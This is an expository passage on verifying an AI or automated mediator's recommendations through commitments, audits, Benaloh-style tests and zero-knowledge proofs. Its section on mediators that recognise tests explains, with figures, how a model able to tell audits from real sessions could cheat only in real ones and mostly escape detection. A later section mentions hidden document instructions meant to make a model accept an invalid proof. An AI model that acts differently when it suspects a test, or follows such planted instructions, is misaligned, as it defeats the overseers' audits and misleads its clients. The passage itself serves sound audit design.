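Neither the mediator nor the players can steer the draw, because the mediator fixed the order before the players chose their numbers, and the players chose without seeing the order. The result is random if at least one of the three acted randomly and kept its choice secret until the others had committed. The current version of *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023), which is about secret rules, uses the same principle. The seller commits to random bits, and the buyers then supply bits that determine which of the seller's bits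 to reverse. The seller can show each buyer only that buyer's part of the outcome and prove it correct.

*Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) applies the principle to data collection. It treats a random procedure as an ordinary calculation whose inputs are the private data and one random number from each side. The person supplying the data commits to the data and their own random number before seeing the other side's.

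A dishonest player could still refuse to reveal its numbers. If the mediator has secretly shown the first player the lists, that player will know every result once the second player reveals its numbers, and can claim a technical fault if it dislikes them. But the players reveal their numbers for all 500 draws together, so it would have to give up the whole batch, not just the rounds that went badly, and the log would show who refused.

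The random number in step 2 must come from a source that the mediator doesn't control. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) suggests using a public service, run by the American standards institute NIST, that publishes 512 random bits every minute. Users can combine these bits with bits from other sources in case the service is unreliable.

The mediator can use the commitments described earlier for everlasting privacy, provided it doesn't choose their base numbers. Allowing that kind of choice broke the Swiss shuffle proofs. The design must still rely partly on computational difficulty. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) proves, for a related problem, that no protocol with a fixed number of rounds can check hidden randomness while keeping both the check and the secrecy secure against unlimited computing power.

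The log can be simple. Each entry can include a hash of the one before, so that changing an old entry would change every later hash. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) uses this design in a system built for companies whose agents exchange proofs. The mediator could still keep two logs and show a different one to each player, but the players can rule this out by comparing the latest hash, which is a single short string. Millions of voters would find it much harder to check that they all see the same bulletin board. If the mediator loses the secrets behind its commitments, the players lose a batch of draws, which is less serious than the loss of votes in Basel.

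None of this stops the mediator from telling one player what it told the other. If both are told to yield and the first player learns this, it will dare and get 7 instead of 6. The second player can't detect the leak from a single round, since the first might really have been told to dare. It can detect the leak over many rounds, because the first player should yield in about half the rounds in which the second is told to yield. Without a leak, the chance of the first player daring in ten such rounds in a row is about one in a thousand. Preventing the leak would require several independent operators to run the mediator together, as in the joint computations described earlier.

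### How many false draws an audit would miss

A mediator that favours the first player could rig some draws by writing "only the first dares" on all three lines. The audit exposes any rigged draw it opens. The chance that it misses them all depends on how many draws are rigged and how many the mediator has to open.

| False draws out of 1,000 | Missed if 500 are opened | Missed if 900 are opened |
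|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 15 billion |

For repeated mediation, opening half of the draws is enough. Each false draw gives the first player 7 instead of an average of 5, so ten of them would raise its average over the remaining 500 rounds by only 0.04. To raise it by 0.1, the mediator would need 25 false draws, and the audit would have about a 1 in 46 million chance of missing them all.

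This protection is much weaker when one round matters more than all the others. A mediator that falsifies a single draw goes undetected half the time, and if it can also choose which draw to use for the important round, one false draw is enough. The players should therefore fix the order of the draws in advance.

In a one-time mediation, the players could have the mediator open 999 of 1,000 draws and use the remaining one. If one draw is false, the chance that they use it is one in a thousand. That may still be too high for a merger between two large companies, especially if the mediator never expects to work for them again. A zero-knowledge proof that the draw in use contains the three permitted pairs in some order would be safer. Mix-net servers already prove this kind of statement about ballots.

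In this game, the mediator could also open every used draw after the players have moved, since the instructions are no longer secret by then. This would expose every false draw, but only after somebody had acted on it. This check would not work for rules that use private reports.

### Tests with invented reports

Suppose two firms report their costs and the mediator recommends a price to each. The mediator can't prepare these recommendations in advance, because they depend on the reports, and it can't open a real session without revealing the costs. Any session it opens must therefore contain invented reports.

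A test could work like the Benaloh challenge. The mediator receives the reports and commits to its recommendations. The firms then announce whether the session was a test. If it was, the mediator reveals everything, and the firms repeat the calculation. If not, the mediator delivers the recommendations. All the reports in a test have to be invented. Otherwise, one firm could submit an invented cost, declare the session a test and read its rival's real cost.

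Both firms therefore have to know about the test beforehand, and a firm that secretly works with the mediator would warn it. An independent auditor could avoid this by posing as both firms, using names that resemble those of ordinary clients. But a mediator that cheats only for one favoured client would treat the auditor's invented firms honestly and pass every test. The system could make such favouritism harder by removing clients' names before the reports reach the program that applies the rule, though a detailed report may still identify its author.

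*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of this kind to catch companies that sell access to one AI model but secretly run a cheaper one. The auditor sends requests like any other customer. After each answer arrives with a commitment to the data behind it, the auditor reveals itself and demands a proof.

The auditor can't just rerun the model and compare answers, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. Guo and colleagues instead measure how far the probabilities behind each word are from those of an exact version of the advertised model. They stay close when the advertised model was used, but often don't when a cheaper one was substituted. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper promoting a commercial system, proposes forcing the hardware to give the same answer every time.

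These audits suit services with huge numbers of customers. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests. In their example, one audit exposes a false answer only 1% of the time, so the chance that a single audit finds anything is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. A 95% chance of catching the company therefore requires about 3,000 audits. A service that answers billions of requests can easily handle that many, and normal service slows by less than 1%, although each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the answer. Nobody could hide 3,000 tests among the sessions of a mediator that holds ten a month. Its operator would also have little reason to save on computing if selling one biased recommendation earned more.

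If the rule is a short program, the mediator can prove that each recommendation follows it, and no tests are needed. Gopalakrishna measured 6.2 milliseconds to prove that a hidden number is below a limit and 1 millisecond to check the 608-byte proof. He excludes proofs about the output of language models. This is another reason to limit the AI model to reading the clients' reports, since they would then need tests only for that step.

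As Gopalakrishna points out, a proof shows that a committed number meets a condition, not that the number matches the company's real records. A mediator that provably follows its rule may still be following an unfair rule. Bicakci (2026) states this limit in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, for hardware checks on AI systems that score grant applications.

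### A mediator that recognises its tests

The Benaloh challenge works only if the device can't distinguish a test from a real vote when it encrypts the ballot. Guo and colleagues make the same assumption about their auditor's requests, but that assumption is doubtful for an AI model.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, given records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested scored highest.

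A model may not notice a test unless somebody asks, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound. But they are an upper bound only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has been able to confirm. Other evidence suggests that models' internal activity differs between tests and real use even when no one asks. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple statistical classifier used the internal activity of each of six open models to separate test prompts from real ones, and scored above 0.7 on the same scale.

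The operator can't solve this by telling the model that every session is real. Models in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) were told this and still put the probability that they were in a test at 15% to 55%. An auditor also can't rely on the model to mention its suspicions. The developers of a model called Beam compared safety tests with real use to see how often the model said it was being tested. The rates were similar for most of the tests, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may notice a test without saying so.

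More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional tests with simulations of real traffic. On three measures of test recognition, GPT-5.2's rates in the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real use, while its rates in traditional tests were much higher. An auditor should therefore base invented reports on real ones, such as old reports that are no longer secret. A narrow format also helps, because a single number between 0 and 100 contains far fewer clues than a business plan. These studies used ordinary chats, coding sessions and safety tests, so nobody knows how well a model would recognise an invented cost report.

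Even an imperfect ability to recognise tests would make them much less effective. Suppose half of all sessions are tests and the mediator cheats ten times. If it can't recognise tests, each attempt has a 50% chance of falling in one, and all ten escape about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose it correctly identifies half of the real sessions and mistakes only one test in 20 for a real session. (A model with a score of 0.89 could do about this well if its ratings of tests and real sessions followed bell curves of equal width.) If it cheats only in sessions it identifies as real, about one attempt in 11 falls in a test, and all ten escape 39% of the time.

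The dare-or-yield design avoids this problem because the mediator commits to all 1,000 draws before anyone chooses which ones to open. Like the printer in Scantegrity, it has finished its work by then, so it can't recognise an audit and act differently. Designers should therefore have the mediator do as much of its work as possible before the audit, and prove the rest correct where they can.

### Why a player must not be able to prove its instruction

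Step 4 of the design has a flaw. When the mediator opens a commitment for a player, it reveals the instruction and the random number used in the commitment. The player can then use the two as a receipt, because anyone who sees both can check them against the log.

A player told to yield normally expects an average payoff of 4. If it has to prove its instruction to the other player before they move, the other will always dare, and the player will get only 2 by yielding. If it dared too, both would get 0.

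Suppose the first player has to prove its instruction in every round. It gets 7 in the third of rounds when it is told to dare and 2 in the rest, so its average falls from 5 to about 3.67. The second player's average rises to about 5.33, so the second player has a reason to demand the proof.

Receipts can do harm even if nobody demands them. A player told to dare loses nothing by showing its receipt. Once players expect this, they will take a withheld receipt to mean "yield", so a player told to yield can't protect itself by hiding its own.

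A signed recommendation has the same effect, though it would be useful in a dispute. Developers of AI agents are moving towards this kind of evidence. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) proposes that agents attach signed records to their claims, so that any recipient can check them without contacting anyone. In a benchmark of 926 messages, 712 of which were lies, the system accepted ten of the lies, while a standard protocol without such records accepted them all. Such records are very useful when an agent claims that a customer approved a refund, but a mediator's recommendations should stay out of them, at least until the players have moved.

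Designated-verifier proofs can avoid this problem by letting the mediator prove to the player what the commitment contains without opening it. The player could have forged such a proof for either instruction, so a rival who saw it could not tell from it which instruction the player received.

As with voters, the channel has to be private. The method also fails if the player runs inside trusted hardware that certifies that its program never forges proofs. Such hardware also makes automatic vote buying possible. A mediator could refuse clients that run this way if it could recognise them.

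The player also loses the evidence it would need in a dispute. It would notice a false instruction, because the mediator could not produce a valid proof for one, but the mediator might send no valid proof and claim that it did. The player should then complain before it moves. The mediator would have to resend the instruction through an arbitrator both sides trust, and the arbitrator would confirm on the log only that a valid proof had arrived. A player that complains falsely gains nothing, because it receives an instruction it already has. But the arbitrator learns the instruction, and the players must trust one more party.

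### Software agents and their owners

Most problems in the experiments with voters occurred because people skipped the check, misunderstood it or overlooked an error. A software agent can check every recommendation in a few milliseconds and stop if the check fails. The check should run as ordinary code outside the agent's language model, for the same reason that Gopalakrishna keeps language models out of his verification system. Someone could hide instructions in a document to persuade the model to report that an invalid proof is valid, but those instructions would not affect code that only does the arithmetic.

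In other respects, agents are worse off than voters. A voter leaves the polling booth with little more than her memory, but an agent's owner can record every message, key and random number. Promising that the agent will erase its secrets doesn't help if the owner has already copied them. Two firms that want to collude can give each other live access to these records, and no proof from the mediator can prevent this. Receipt-freeness therefore protects an agent mainly from outsiders and from rivals that its owner doesn't want to help.

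In small groups, the recommendation itself can also reveal the reports. Suppose two firms report costs of 30 and 45, and the rule tells both to charge the average, 37.5. The first firm can double this and subtract its own 30 to learn that its rival reported 45. With ten firms, it would learn only the total of the other nine reported costs.

Limiting the output is not enough to keep inputs private if people can repeat the session. A single answer of "first" or "second" reveals little about two incomes, but if one person's number stays the same, the other can change theirs each time and halve the range of possible values with every answer. With the 32-bit numbers in the example from Shumailov and colleagues, 32 sessions are enough to find the exact income. A model that retains nothing between sessions can't detect this, so another part of the system has to count the sessions and enforce a limit.

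The rule can also add random noise to its recommendations, so that each one reveals less about the clients' reports but is also less accurate. The clients would then need to know that the mediator had drawn the noise as the rule specifies, since it could otherwise pass off a bias as chance. Researchers have begun to solve this problem for simple statistics. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) shows how to prove that a randomized median of several parties' private numbers came from the correct random procedure, while revealing almost nothing else about the numbers. With only two clients, however, hiding either report may take so much noise that the recommendation is no longer worth following.
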